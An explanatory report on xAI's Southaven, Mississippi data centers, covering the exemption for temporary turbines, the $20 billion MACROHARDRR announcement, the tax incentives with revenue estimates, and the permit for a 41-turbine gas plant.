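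MDEQ replied that the new rule did not require states to issue permits for temporary turbines. "That decision remains with each state, based on its own permitting regulations," its spokesperson wrote, according to News From The States' *State to hold permit hearing for xAI turbines in Southaven*. The agency told Floodlight that the turbines were still portable or mobile units under state law. This leaves MDEQ with the narrower argument that "mobile sources" in the state rule include machines that the EPA treats as stationary, even though the rule is part of a plan for carrying out the federal law.

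MDEQ later described its decision somewhat differently. In its 2025 letter, it treated the exemption as following from the rule once the two conditions were met, but in its 2026 order, it wrote that it had "exercised its discretion" to let the turbines run as mobile sources. An agency with discretion could also have refused or attached binding conditions. The dispute went to federal court in April 2026.

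Under federal law, a permit for a new source this large requires public notice and comment, air quality modeling and binding limits based on the best available pollution controls. The exemption required none of these. The Daily Memphian reported MDEQ's approval within a week in *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025), so the NAACP's claim in its notice that xAI kept nearby families "entirely in the dark" is too strong. But residents learned of the approval only after MDEQ had granted it, and the letter did not mention how many turbines were coming.

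### Why the company chose speed

Trailer-mounted turbines are an expensive and inefficient way to make electricity. Michael Thomas, the chief executive of Cleanview, argues that data center developers accept this because a delay costs them more. In *Bypassing the Grid*, he explains why so many companies are building their own power plants by citing the firm's estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a wider range of $9 million to $25 million, based on companies' public disclosures, and puts the extra cost of on-site gas power at only 2 to 6% of revenue.

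If Cleanview's estimate applies to IT power, the first computers at Colossus 2 could bring in $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year, or about $200 million to $240 million a month. They started running in October 2025. The permit for the permanent plant took about seven months and was issued on March 11, 2026. Waiting for it would have delayed the computers by about five months and lost $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue, and the company would still have had to build the plant.

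The possible fines were small compared with the estimated revenue. The NAACP's complaint puts the maximum at $124,426 per day of violation. If a court fined each of the three violations in the notice separately, the total would be about $373,000 a day. Cleanview's estimate implies revenue of at least $6.5 million a day from the same computers. A court order to shut down the turbines would have been a much greater threat than the fines.

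These calculations overstate what xAI was earning. Cleanview's estimate is for AI data centers in general, many of which rent their computers to paying customers. xAI was using Colossus 2 to train Grok, and training brings in no money until people pay for the finished model. In 2025 the company mainly gained time, because it could train its next models months earlier than if it had waited for a permit or a new grid connection.

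## December 2025 to January 2026: the building purchase and the $20 billion announcement

### The purchase

On December 30, 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that xAI had bought a building outside Memphis for a third very large data center, citing property records and a person with direct knowledge of the project. Musk confirmed the purchase on X the same day, writing that "xAI has bought a third building called MACROHARDRR" and that it would take the company's training compute "to almost 2GW".

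Musk did not say where the building was, as Varghese (2025), in *Musk's xAI buys third building to expand AI compute power*, pointed out. The property records did. MZX Tech had bought 2400 Stateline Road in Southaven on December 23, according to Our Tupelo's *Is Elon Musk's xAI adding another data center in DeSoto County?*

The 810,000-square-foot building, a former GXO Logistics warehouse, is less than a quarter of a mile from the Southaven power plant, according to Mississippi Free Press' *As Musk's xAI Data Centers Encroach on Southaven*. It is also near the Tulane Road building, although Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) says the two adjoin. The purchase gave xAI a finished shell close to both its turbines and its newest computers.

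The Information linked the purchase to xAI's goal of having 1 million chips online. It also noted that xAI was unusual in building, running and powering its own data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied more on outside developers and large cloud providers. xAI was doing this even though it was still working out how to make money from Grok.

### The name

The name MACROHARDRR replaces both halves of "Microsoft" with their opposites. Varghese wrote that it was "potentially" a play on Microsoft's name, while The Decoder's *xAI snaps up Mississippi warehouse for third massive data center* called it a "not-so-subtle dig". The name also builds on Macrohard, a project in which Musk wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to build software from the ground up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk purchases third building at Memphis site to expand xAI's training capacity*.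 The extra letters presumably reflect Musk's pronunciation, "Macroharder".

Mississippi Free Press describes the data center as part of the Macrohard project, but the two may share little more than a name. Musk presented the building as more training capacity for Colossus, and SuperTalk reported that the Colossus sites train Grok and xAI's other models. Macrohard's agents could well run on those models, but neither Musk's post nor the governor's announcement reserved the building for them.

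### The claims of January 8

Reeves made the announcement inside the warehouse. xAI sent Armstrong, its chief financial officer, and James Burnham, its general counsel, who appear in a photograph with Hardiman (2026), in *Leaders tout xAI's investment in Southaven data center*. Musk did not attend but supplied a statement for the press release. The main claims came from different people:

| Claim | Who made it |
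|---|---|
| Investment of more than $20 billion | Reeves and the Governor's Office; Bill Cork, MDA's executive director, also cited $20 billion |
| Largest private investment in Mississippi's history | Reeves |
| Hundreds of permanent jobs | Reeves and the Governor's Office |
| Thousands of indirect subcontracting jobs | Reeves |
| Nearly 2 GW of computing power | Musk, Armstrong and the Governor's Office |
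| Operations from February 2026 | Armstrong and the Governor's Office |

The Governor's Office also published a fact sheet that called environmental responsibility a "core commitment" for xAI, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's xAI to build $20 billion data center in Mississippi*.

Reeves's claim of a record is correct for announced amounts. SuperTalk reported that Amazon's two data centers in Madison County, at more than $10 billion, had been the state's largest project, and that Compass Data Centers was planning a $10 billion campus in Meridian. Reeves said that xAI's investment was twice the previous record. DeSoto County News' *xAI announces record-breaking $20 billion supercomputer investment in Southaven* reported it as "more than double". The exact ratio can't be calculated because "more than $10 billion" and "more than $20 billion" are both minimums. Amazon was also still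 building, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much any of these companies had spent in Mississippi.

Reeves also said the investment was 50 times larger than major projects the state had celebrated a few years earlier, which would put those projects at about $400 million each.

The jobs are harder to assess because neither Reeves nor the Governor's Office gave a number or a date. Mississippi Free Press reported that MACROHARDRR would initially employ 145 people. The "hundreds" of jobs in the press release were "throughout DeSoto County", so they may include jobs at the power plant. The subcontracting jobs are probably mostly in construction, so many would be temporary.

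On January 6, two days before the governor's event, GXO, the building's previous occupant, notified the state that it was closing a Southaven operation on January 31. The closure affected 220 workers, according to the Mississippi Department of Employment Security's *Worker Adjustment & Retraining Notifications* (2026), which attributes it to the economy and changes in market demand. Local reporting links the closure to xAI, as in the headline of Ashby (2026), *GXO closes Southaven warehouse as xAI moves in*. GXO later leased an 863,176-square-foot warehouse in Olive Branch, also in DeSoto County, because xAI had bought two of its local spaces, according to The Daily Memphian's *GXO Logistics leasing bulk warehouse in Olive Branch* (2026).

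If all 220 people worked at 2400 Stateline Road and none moved to Olive Branch, the building would have reopened with 75 fewer jobs than before. Neither condition is certain, because the state's list has no street address and Mississippi Free Press wrote that "dozens" of GXO employees lost their jobs after the sale. The 145 new positions would be a net gain for the county only if the closure cost it fewer than 145 jobs, which would require GXO to have kept more than 75 of the 220 workers.

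The February date was very ambitious, as it fell only 40 to 67 days after xAI bought the building. Colossus 1 had taken the company 122 days, and the same pace in Southaven would have meant opening in late April. However, the 122 days covered a cluster of 100,000 processors, while the Governor's Office said only that xAI expected to "begin data center operations", without specifying how many computers that meant. According to Nvidia, training at Colossus 1 had started 19 days after the first rack arrived, so it was at least conceivable that a small first group of machines could be running in February.

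### How much of the 2 GW belongs to MACROHARDRR

The 2 GW was a total for all of xAI's data centers around Memphis. SuperTalk quoted Armstrong as saying that once everything was online, xAI would have "about two gigawatts of coherent compute in this area", and that it planned to expand further after that.

Several publications nevertheless attributed the full 2 GW to the new building. Converge Digest's *xAI Commits $20B to 2 GW AI Data Center in Mississippi* does so in its headline, although the article correctly gives 2 GW as the company's total. The same mismatch appears in Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI bets $20B on Mississippi*, whose full headline refers to a "2GW AI data center project". Data Center Map's *xAI MACROHARDRR* lists the building's own potential capacity as "almost 2GW". Musk's post is easy to misread this way because it mentions only one building and one figure. The building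 was meant to bring xAI's total capacity to 2 GW, a good part of which the company already had.

Epoch AI's estimates for the other sites put an upper limit on MACROHARDRR's share. Colossus 1 had 340 MW of IT power in July 2025, and the first computers in the Tulane Road building had about 239 MW in October, or about 579 MW together. Musk did not specify which kind of power he meant, so the table uses Epoch AI's ratios to calculate all three possibilities. The last column assumes that xAI keeps the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and uses the remaining power for GB200 processors, like those in the first group at Tulane Road.

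| Meaning of "2 GW" | Already installed by October 2025 | Still to come | Chips that 2 GW could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.1 million |
| IT power | 0.6 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.0 million |
| Total demand | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.7 million |

MACROHARDRR could therefore account for at most 1.5 GW. Its real share had to be smaller, because some of the increase would go to Tulane Road, where xAI was still building. The table also shows that, if Musk meant server power, about three quarters of the 2 GW did not exist in the autumn of 2025. When Musk called Colossus "by far the most powerful AI system on Earth", he was describing what it would become.

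The chip counts help clarify whether Musk's 2 GW referred to server power, IT power or total demand. Either of the first two would fit xAI's goal of 1 million chips fairly well, but 2 GW of total demand would support well under 1 million. This makes it less likely that Musk meant total demand, though the evidence is only suggestive, since newer chips may draw more electricity than GB200s and xAI never said that the two targets were the same.

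If so, the sites would need roughly 2.8 to 3.2 GW at full load, and xAI had not publicly shown where that power would come from. The permanent power plant it had discussed with MDEQ would generate 1.2 GW, and the grid connections at Colossus 1 would add at most 300 MW. Even if xAI also kept every temporary turbine it had in Southaven in early January, contrary to what it had told the state, the total would be about 2.1 GW, not counting the backup turbines in Memphis. In February 2026, Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI's Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* criticized xAI for giving no details about how it would power the third data center.

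### Whether anything commits xAI to $20 billion

The Mississippi Governor's Office wrote that the project "will represent a corporate investment exceeding $20 billion" but gave no breakdown of the sum or date by which xAI would spend it. In the press release and the local reports, the figure comes from state officials, while the quotations from Musk and Armstrong are about computing power and speed.

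The building has 810,000 square feet, so $20 billion comes to about $24,700 per square foot. Most of the money must therefore be for chips and other equipment, spending elsewhere in Southaven, or both. Accounts differ on what the figure covers. The Associated Press reported that xAI would spend it on the data center, while SuperTalk included "additional computing infrastructure". Nobody said whether it included the power plant. xAI could also eventually spend more than $20 billion by buying chips over several years and replacing them as they age, without ever having $20 billion of equipment in Southaven at one time.

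No document published with the announcement obliges xAI to spend the money. A press release is not a contract, and this one reports an expected total. The formal approvals that can be traced are for tax treatment:

- An agenda of the Mississippi Development Authority lists the approval of MZX Tech as a "data center enterprise" in DeSoto County, which qualifies it for the state's data center incentive.
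- Another of the agency's meeting papers lists the approval of a fee-in-lieu agreement between DeSoto County and MZX Tech.

Neither entry mentions $20 billion or any other amount of investment. The fee-in-lieu agreement is a contract and could contain a minimum, but that would be a condition for receiving the tax reduction, not a promise to spend a particular sum. The sales tax exemption applies to what the company buys. If xAI bought half as much equipment, it would save about half as much sales tax, and the announcement includes no penalty.

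The $20 billion is best treated as a forecast that xAI allowed the state to publish. It was not implausible, given how many chips xAI wanted, and the company had some credibility because it had already filled one Memphis factory with 230,000 of them. But Mississippi's officials described it as an investment the state had already won. "This record-shattering $20 billion investment is an amazing start" to the year, Reeves said in the release.

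On January 6, Southaven's Board of Aldermen approved $3.46 million in improvements to Stateline Road, which an xAI subsidiary would pay for, according to DeSoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*. The subsidiary appears in the article as "MCX Tech", almost certainly a misprint for MZX Tech. The board also approved emergency spending on a traffic signal at Tulane and Stateline roads.

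### First reactions

State officials treated the announcement as proof that their approach to business worked. Reeves said the main incentive for xAI was that "Mississippi is open for business". According to Corder and Tyson (2026), in *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*, Cork emphasized speed and certainty, and said that xAI had asked for no special tax treatment and was using incentives already in state law. Armstrong credited the state's responsiveness for much of the company's progress.

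"Any city in the world would love to have this project," Musselwhite, Southaven's mayor, said at the event. Two days earlier he had told the aldermen that xAI would bring DeSoto County $60 million a year by 2028. That included $20 million for Southaven's general fund, equal to almost a quarter of the city's $83 million annual budget. The projection was the mayor's own and depended on how much taxable property xAI brought to the city.

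Opponents had organized before the governor arrived. At the same January 6 meeting, Shannon Samsa, a health-care worker who had founded the Safe and Sound Coalition, presented a petition with more than 700 signatures. "Not all money is good money, mayor," Samsa said. The Associated Press reported that the petition had more than 900 signatures by the afternoon of January 8.

Samsa's petition, *Shut Down the Unpermitted xAI Power Plant in Southaven*, demands that the city and MDEQ immediately shut down the gas turbines at 2875 Stanton Road. News reports described it more broadly, as a call to end all of xAI's operations in the area. Residents at the meeting also objected to the disruption from the power plant, but accepted that the Stateline Road purchase would bring jobs, according to DeSoto County News.

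The distinction became harder to maintain after January 8, because the new computers would need electricity and Armstrong had called Southaven "home of the power" behind the supercomputer. xAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about environmental concerns, which the NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center had already raised in Memphis.

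## January 2026: the tax incentives from Mississippi, DeSoto County and Southaven

Mississippi waives several state taxes for the data center under its Data Center Incentive, and DeSoto County and Southaven have agreed to accept a fee in place of ordinary property tax. A public statute sets the state's terms for every certified data center. The county and the city negotiated their own terms, and the governor's announcement did not include the figures.

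### Who qualifies for the state incentive

A company qualifies if it owns or operates a data center, invests at least $20 million in Mississippi and creates at least 20 full-time jobs, according to FindLaw's *Mississippi Code Title 57. Planning, Research and Development § 57-113-21*. The jobs must pay an average of at least 125% of the state's average wage. Lin (2026) reports in *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?* that the state's average wage is about $49,700, so the minimum average for these jobs is about $62,100 a year.

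xAI's announced investment is 1,000 times the minimum, but the number of jobs it must create is still 20. WBHM's *Data centers bring billions to Mississippi. Are the investments worth the risk?* gives the minimum investment as $20 billion, which must be a misprint.

Until 2019 a company had to invest $50 million and create 50 jobs at 150% of the average wage. Legislators said they lowered the requirements to attract more data centers, and that MDA, the state's development agency, had asked for the change. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, told Lin that data centers were much smaller then and that the program "was created for an industry that doesn't exist anymore".

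The statute behind these incentives dates from 2010. An Associated Press story in Newsday gives the year as 2024, probably because of a mix-up with a separate package that the Legislature passed for Amazon that year.

Under *Miss. Code § 57-113-25*, the exemption lasts ten years once MDA certifies a company. The company can't transfer it to another business without MDA's approval. The company must also sign an agreement that sets performance requirements and lets the state recover some or all of the waived tax if the company misses them. According to Lin, MDA calls this "a performance contract" and reviews each company annually.

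The performance requirements do not legally have to match what a company announces. xAI's agreement may hold it to close to $20 billion, but if the agreement only repeats the statutory minimum, xAI could comply by spending $20 million.

### The taxes that the state waives

The statute exempts a certified company from:

- Sales and use tax on building materials and equipment for the original construction or an expansion.
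- Sales and use tax on replacement hardware, software and other technology needed to run the data center.
- State income tax.
- Franchise tax, which Mississippi charges on the capital a company employs there.

Use tax is the equivalent of sales tax for goods a company buys elsewhere and brings into the state, so it is the relevant tax for most chips.

The Mississippi Governor's Office confirmed only the sales and use tax exemption for xAI. Its release says the exemption covers "all computing and equipment software", which literally means only software. The trade magazine Area Development describes the same program as exempting "all computing equipment and software", so the release probably has the words in the wrong order.

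xAI almost certainly receives the other two exemptions as well. The statute grants them to every certified company, and the Associated Press reported that the state would waive xAI's corporate income and franchise taxes. When Compass Datacenters announced its Meridian campus, the release from the Mississippi governor's office listed both. The income tax exemption is worth nothing until a company has taxable profits, though, while the sales tax exemption saves money as soon as it buys a chip.

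The ten-year limit matters because servers need replacing every few years. xAI could fill the building and later replace everything in it without paying sales tax, but it would pay tax on chips it bought after the exemption expired. In 2025 a state Senate bill proposed up to two ten-year extensions for data centers that carry out a $100 million expansion, according to the Clarke County Tribune. Josh Harkins, a Republican senator who supported the bill, said Mississippi's constitution did not allow tax incentives to run longer than ten years. But Amazon has a permanent exemption for equipment purchases under its 2024 package, so the limit evidently has exceptions.

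### How a fee-in-lieu agreement works

Mississippi counties tax equipment as well as land and buildings, so a data center full of chips would ordinarily owe a lot of property tax. A fee-in-lieu agreement lets a company pay less. The statute, as published by FindLaw, allows counties and cities to offer one to a private company that invests at least $60 million. MDA must approve the agreement, which then binds future county boards and city governments.

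The calculation has three steps:

1. The county assessor values the company's property each year, which determines the ordinary tax.
2. The company pays a fraction of that tax, usually no less than one-third. The agreement can set a fixed dollar amount instead, but the company must pay one-third of the ordinary tax if that is higher.
3. The county or city divides the fee with the schools, whose share must be at least proportional to their share of the tax rate.

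Suppose the ordinary tax on a data center were $90 million a year, including $50 million for schools. At the one-third minimum, the company would pay $30 million and the schools would get at least $16.7 million. The schools would receive up to $33.3 million less than under full taxation, but at least $16.7 million more than with no data center.

Mississippi counties and cities may generally exempt new businesses from local property tax, but not from the part that funds schools. A 2026 bill in the Mississippi Legislature restates this rule. Fee-in-lieu agreements are an exception, so schools lose more under them than under an ordinary local tax break.

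An agreement can last up to 30 years, but no single item of property can have the reduced tax rate for more than ten. A data center's land and building would be fully taxed from the eleventh year. A server that the company replaced after five years would never reach the limit, and its replacement could start a new ten-year period. Because most of a data center's value is in its equipment, the law would let a company keep a discount on most of its property's value for the full 30 years, unless the county or city negotiated stricter terms.

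The discount can also cover leased property. This could matter in Southaven, where xAI obtained turbines through its joint venture with Solaris.

The statute allows a fee as low as one-tenth of the ordinary tax for projects that qualify for one other property tax exemption, if the parties signed before July 1, 2026. Nothing in the announcement suggests that xAI used this provision.

### What officials have disclosed about the Southaven terms

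The Mississippi Governor's Office wrote that Southaven and DeSoto County were "supporting xAI's projects through fee-in-lieu agreements". It did not give the percentage that xAI will pay, the length of the agreements or the schools' share. The Associated Press (AP) reported "substantially reduced property taxes", which could describe almost any fee the law allows. The Mississippi Development Authority did not immediately answer the AP's question about how much tax revenue the state would give up.

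In July 2026 Lin reported that Madison County, where Amazon is building, was the only county in Mississippi to publish its estimated fee-in-lieu payments and the only one to tie the fee percentage to specific project benchmarks, which means DeSoto County did neither. In November Harress wrote that the details of Mississippi's data center deals "remain hidden from the public", citing a Commercial Appeal article from March about xAI in Southaven.

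The closest thing to an official estimate for Southaven is Mayor Musselwhite's projection of $60 million a year for DeSoto County, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate the discount. If the $60 million consists entirely of fees set at the minimum, one-third of the ordinary tax, the ordinary tax would be $180 million and local government would forgo $120 million a year. If the fees are two-thirds of the ordinary tax, it would forgo $30 million a year. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reported in September that MZX Tech had agreed to pay Southaven a one-time $40 million in a land exchange. The $60 million presumably excludes that payment.

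Madison County has disclosed more about its agreement with Amazon. For the first ten years of each data center's operation, Amazon pays a fee equal to one-third of the ordinary tax. The fee rises if Amazon doesn't invest $10 billion by 2030, create 700 jobs by 2036 and keep them for five years. The county expects about $28 million in 2027 from the first five data centers and more than $1 billion over ten years. About half of the first payment will go toward the county's loan for infrastructure around the project, according to *Canton and Madison County schools anticipate millions of dollars* (Bose, 2026).

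Even with the discount, Canton's public schools expect these payments to bring in more than $7 million in early 2027 and $17 million a year by 2029. By 2038, as the reduced rates expire, the district could receive more than $35 million a year, about half of its current budget.

But Amazon has challenged the valuation on which the fees depend. The county assessor valued each of the five data centers at $292 million, and Amazon put the figure at $69 million. The county board upheld the assessor, but Amazon could still go to court. If it won, a fee based on the valuation would fall by about three quarters. DeSoto County faces the same risk if xAI's fee is a percentage of the ordinary tax, because the value of chips is hard to establish and falls quickly. Musselwhite's $60 million figure also depends on the valuation.

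Mississippi's fee-in-lieu law does not require anything like the fund that Memphis created for the neighborhoods around the project.

### The value of the sales tax exemption

Mississippi's general sales tax rate is 7%, according to Avalara's *Mississippi sales tax applies to computer software and computer software services* (2023). The Mississippi Department of Revenue lists the same rate for software. A state tax rule in the Mississippi Secretary of State's *Computer Equipment, Software, and Services* makes computer hardware taxable at the regular retail rate unless an exemption applies. The state has only two local sales taxes, so 7% is the right rate for an estimate.

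How much of the $20 billion would go to exempt equipment is a guess. Mississippi Today's *Mississippi Marketplace* described the investment as covering a power plant as well as the data center, and some of the money has to pay for land and labor. The turbines would be exempt only if MDA certified the power plant as part of the data center's facilities. A reasonable example is $15 billion, or three quarters of the total:

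| Exempt purchases | Sales or use tax at 7% |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.70 billion |
| $15 billion | $1.05 billion |
| $20 billion | $1.40 billion |

The middle row assumes that xAI spends all $15 billion during the ten-year exemption and that it would otherwise have paid the full rate. It excludes income tax, franchise tax and the property tax discount. If xAI bought a second generation of chips before the exemption expired, the total would be higher.

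Sherwood News made the same kind of estimate for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, where the exemption lasts 20 years (Fortune, 2026). It multiplied about $35 billion of GPUs by a combined state and local tax rate of 9.56% and got roughly $3.3 billion. An exemption on the same chips would save Meta about $2.5 billion in Mississippi, where the rate is lower.

At Musselwhite's projected rate, DeSoto County would take 17.5 years to receive $1.05 billion. But the sales tax exemption mostly costs the state, while the property fees go to the county, the city and the schools. Southaven could therefore gain substantially while Mississippi as a whole loses money.

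There is no published estimate of state revenue from xAI to compare with the $1.05 billion in waived sales tax in the example, but there is one for Amazon. Mississippi's state economist projected that Amazon's initial $10 billion project would bring the state $41.3 million during construction and $153.7 million in its first 15 years of operation, a total of $195 million. Doubling that for a $20 billion investment gives $390 million, a little over a third of the waived tax. This probably overstates the revenue from xAI, because Amazon's package requires 1,000 jobs and xAI has promised far fewer.

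### The number of jobs

The job figures from January ranged from the Mississippi Free Press's initial 145 to the governor's "hundreds". Harress gave a lower figure of 100 jobs for a Southaven development of six data centers, linking to a Mississippi Today article from January 8. No one was publicly discussing six data centers in January, so Harress probably applied an estimate for the original project to the larger one.

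The table divides $20 billion of investment and $1.05 billion of waived sales tax by each figure.

| Permanent jobs | Basis | Investment per job | Waived sales tax per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Minimum under the statute | $1 billion | $52.5 million |
| 100 | Harress, citing Mississippi Today | $200 million | $10.5 million |
| 145 | Mississippi Free Press | $138 million | $7.2 million |
| 200 | Lowest number that fits "hundreds" | $100 million | $5.3 million |

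Data centers generally employ few people for their cost. AVAIO Digital's $6 billion project near Jackson, which has the same state incentive, will create at least 60 direct jobs, according to the Mississippi governor's office. That is up to $100 million per job, the same as in the most favorable row for xAI.

*These Are Subsidies, Not Capitalism*, an opinion column in The Local Voice, cites a Good Jobs First estimate that large data center deals cost taxpayers an average of $1.9 million per permanent job. xAI would need about 550 permanent jobs to bring the waived sales tax per job down to that average, before counting the property tax discount or any jobs the county lost when GXO left the building.

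In September 2026 SpaceXAI advertised more than 100 jobs, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI posts more than 100 jobs in Memphis area*. These were vacancies across the whole Memphis area, including Tennessee, so they don't show how many people worked in Southaven.

On any of these figures, jobs are a poor argument for the incentive, and taxes are a better one. At the minimum average salary, 100 jobs would pay about $6.2 million a year in total.

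### Whether xAI would have come anyway

MDA argues that an exemption costs nothing if the company would otherwise have built in another state, because Mississippi would never have collected the tax. The agency calls the incentive "the entry fee for a competition that Mississippi did not design". According to Lin, 38 states offer tax incentives to data centers, and all of them exempt at least some computing equipment from sales tax. A state that taxed that equipment in full would be at a disadvantage in attracting a company that plans to spend billions on chips.

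The data center industry also argues that taxing only part of a very large tax base still raises a lot of money. In a report commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, PwC estimated that existing data centers directly contributed $141 million in Mississippi state and local taxes in 2024, 29% more than the year before. Dan Diorio, the coalition's vice president of state policy, says the economic activity data centers generate far outweighs the cost of the exemptions.

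Tarczynska argues that officials often subsidize projects that would happen anyway, and that Mississippi's program is unusually broad because it also covers income and property taxes. The Center for Economic Accountability, an advocacy group, named the similar Compass deal in Meridian the worst economic development deal of the year.

The best evidence on this point comes from Georgia, where state auditors estimated in 2025 that 70% of data centers would have been built without the sales tax exemption. The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in fiscal year 2025. The auditors also found that it added more than $1.2 billion in value to the state's economy, though only a fraction of that would return to the state as tax revenue. They warned that repealing incentives might discourage companies.

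The disagreement can be put in terms of probability. With the exemption, Mississippi's state and local governments receive whatever other revenue the project produces. Without it, they would receive that revenue plus $1.05 billion in sales tax, but only if xAI still came. The exemption breaks even when the two expected amounts are equal:

| Chance that xAI would have come anyway | Other public revenue needed to break even |
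|---|---|
| 30% | $0.45 billion |
| 50% | $1.05 billion |
| 70% | $2.45 billion |
| 90% | $9.45 billion |

Musselwhite's $60 million a year for ten years, plus the $390 million scaled up from Amazon, comes to about $1.0 billion. On those numbers, the exemption pays for itself only if the chance was at most a little under 50%. This rough calculation leaves out the cost of public services and pollution, and a project that operated for 30 years could bring in much more.

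xAI's own history suggests that the chance was higher than that. It built its first Memphis data center without a property tax discount, which is some evidence that it did not need one in Southaven, though this says less about the sales tax exemption. By the time of the announcement, it also had a power plant site and a data center close to the warehouse, and a building in another part of the country would have had neither advantage. State officials themselves credited speed and a welcoming government, and said that xAI had asked for no special treatment.

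The state incentive was already law when xAI chose Southaven, so the company could include the savings in its plans before the Mississippi Development Authority approved anything. In Atlanta, xAI and X received a property tax discount worth an estimated $10.1 million in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it applied to $700 million of equipment they had already bought, in a data center where X had operated for a decade. Although this looks like a subsidy for a decision already made, X had been negotiating for more than a year and may also have counted on the savings in advance.

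The exemption may also have influenced how much equipment xAI put on the Mississippi side. Because its buildings around the state line can work as one cluster, it could install new chips in either state. The Georgia estimate doesn't capture this choice because it concerns whether companies build a data center at all.

In June 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker paused his state's data center incentives, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott suggested repealing his state's sales tax exemption for data centers. But many Mississippi leaders told Lin that their program was working well. Percy Bland, the mayor of Meridian, expects the Compass project to double the city's budget over eight to ten years.

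## January to November 2026: the permit for a permanent 41-turbine power plant

Mississippi allowed each temporary turbine to stay at the Southaven power plant for less than 12 months, so xAI needed an air permit to generate electricity there for longer. On March 10, 2026, the Permit Board approved one for 41 permanent turbines with a combined generating capacity of about 1.2 GW. Opponents challenged the permit in April, and the board upheld it in November after a second, more formal hearing.

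### The plant and its emissions

The turbines average about 29 MW each but vary in size. DeSoto County News, in *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*, lists 17 Solar PGM-130s, 16 Solar Titan 350s and eight ProEnergy 6000PEs. If a PGM-130 produces about as much as the 16.5 MW SMT-130s already on the site, the 17 PGM-130s would supply around 280 MW and the other 24 turbines would average about 38 MW. With every turbine working, the plant could run close to 400,000 processors like the first ones at Colossus 2, at roughly 3 kilowatts each.

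The application describes the plant as a "new greenfield major source" made up of "simple cycle combustion turbines", according to a document quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. Simple cycle turbines don't recover heat from the exhaust. "Greenfield" means the company was not adding to an existing permitted source, since the old Duke Energy plant's permit had ended in 2010.

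The permanent turbines have three kinds of pollution control. Low-emissions combustion limits how much nitrogen oxide forms, and selective catalytic reduction removes most of what does form. An oxidation catalyst turns carbon monoxide and partly burned fuel, including formaldehyde, into carbon dioxide and water.

512 Pixels reported that xAI's consultants modeled the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at about 423.4 tons a year, which would make it the second-worst polluter in DeSoto County. If the plant ran continuously at 1.2 GW, that would be about 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour, or roughly 2 parts per million in the exhaust of turbines of ordinary efficiency. The consultant had given the same level for the SMT-130s. Generating the same amount of electricity at the 25 parts per million of the temporary TM2500s would emit around 5,000 tons. The company's estimate is therefore plausible for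 this equipment, but it depends on the catalysts working almost all the time.

Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites the application's totals of more than 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases. If the first total covers the same design as the nitrogen oxide estimate, nearly 900 tons of it would be other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide, volatile organic compounds and particles.

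Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so emissions of 6 million tons a year from a 1.2 GW plant imply that the turbines convert about 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another turbine, can exceed 55%. It would release over a third less carbon dioxide for the same electricity, but it takes longer to build.

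### How the permit sets its limits

Under the federal Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) program, a new plant of this kind is a major source if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. MDEQ estimated that the Southaven plant could exceed that threshold for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. The board's decision in March concerned the permit to construct. The later permit to operate falls under a different program, Title V, which has a 100-ton threshold.

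The PSD classification means the plant must pass two tests before construction. First, the company must use the "best available control technology", which the Clean Air Act defines as the greatest reduction in emissions that is achievable once the regulator has considered energy use, environmental effects and cost. In practice, regulators usually list the available controls, discard any that would not work at the plant and rank the rest. They choose the most effective one unless there is a good reason to move down the list. The result becomes an emission limit. The plant must then keep using those controls for as long as it operates, as the NAACP notes in its lawsuit over the temporary turbines.

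The second test uses a computer model of how the wind spreads the plant's emissions. The modelers add those emissions to the pollution already in the air and compare the result with the national air quality standards. A plant fails if it would cause or contribute to a violation. Even a plant with the best control technology can therefore fail if it is too large for its location.

PSD applies where the EPA classifies the air as meeting the national standard for a pollutant. In a "nonattainment" area, which officially fails the standard, a major source must meet stricter technology requirements and obtain offsets, which are emission reductions at other polluters nearby. Mississippi had no nonattainment areas in July 2022, according to MDEQ's *Air Permitting in Mississippi* (2022), and MDEQ processed xAI's application under PSD. The opponents' most important legal argument was that MDEQ should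 have required offsets anyway.

### A draft with a deadline

MDEQ sent its first draft of the permit to the EPA on December 22, 2025. Jeffrey Bland of MDEQ's permits division wrote that upper management had directed that the permit be "at public notice" by January 15. He asked for comments by January 6, which gave the EPA 15 days over Christmas and New Year. On January 14, staff at the EPA's southeastern office referred to a "rush to get this permit finalized". The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) obtained the emails, which appear in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with ‘dread’* (2026).

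MDEQ denied rushing or bypassing the process. Its spokesperson, Jan Schaefer, said the company's construction schedule depended partly on the one-year limit for temporary turbines. Staff had therefore asked whether the draft could be ready in January, provided the modeling met all the requirements.

Schaefer's answer is reasonable up to a point, because an agency may plan around an applicant's schedule. But it also shows that the approaching end of the one-year temporary exemption became a reason to hurry the permanent permit.

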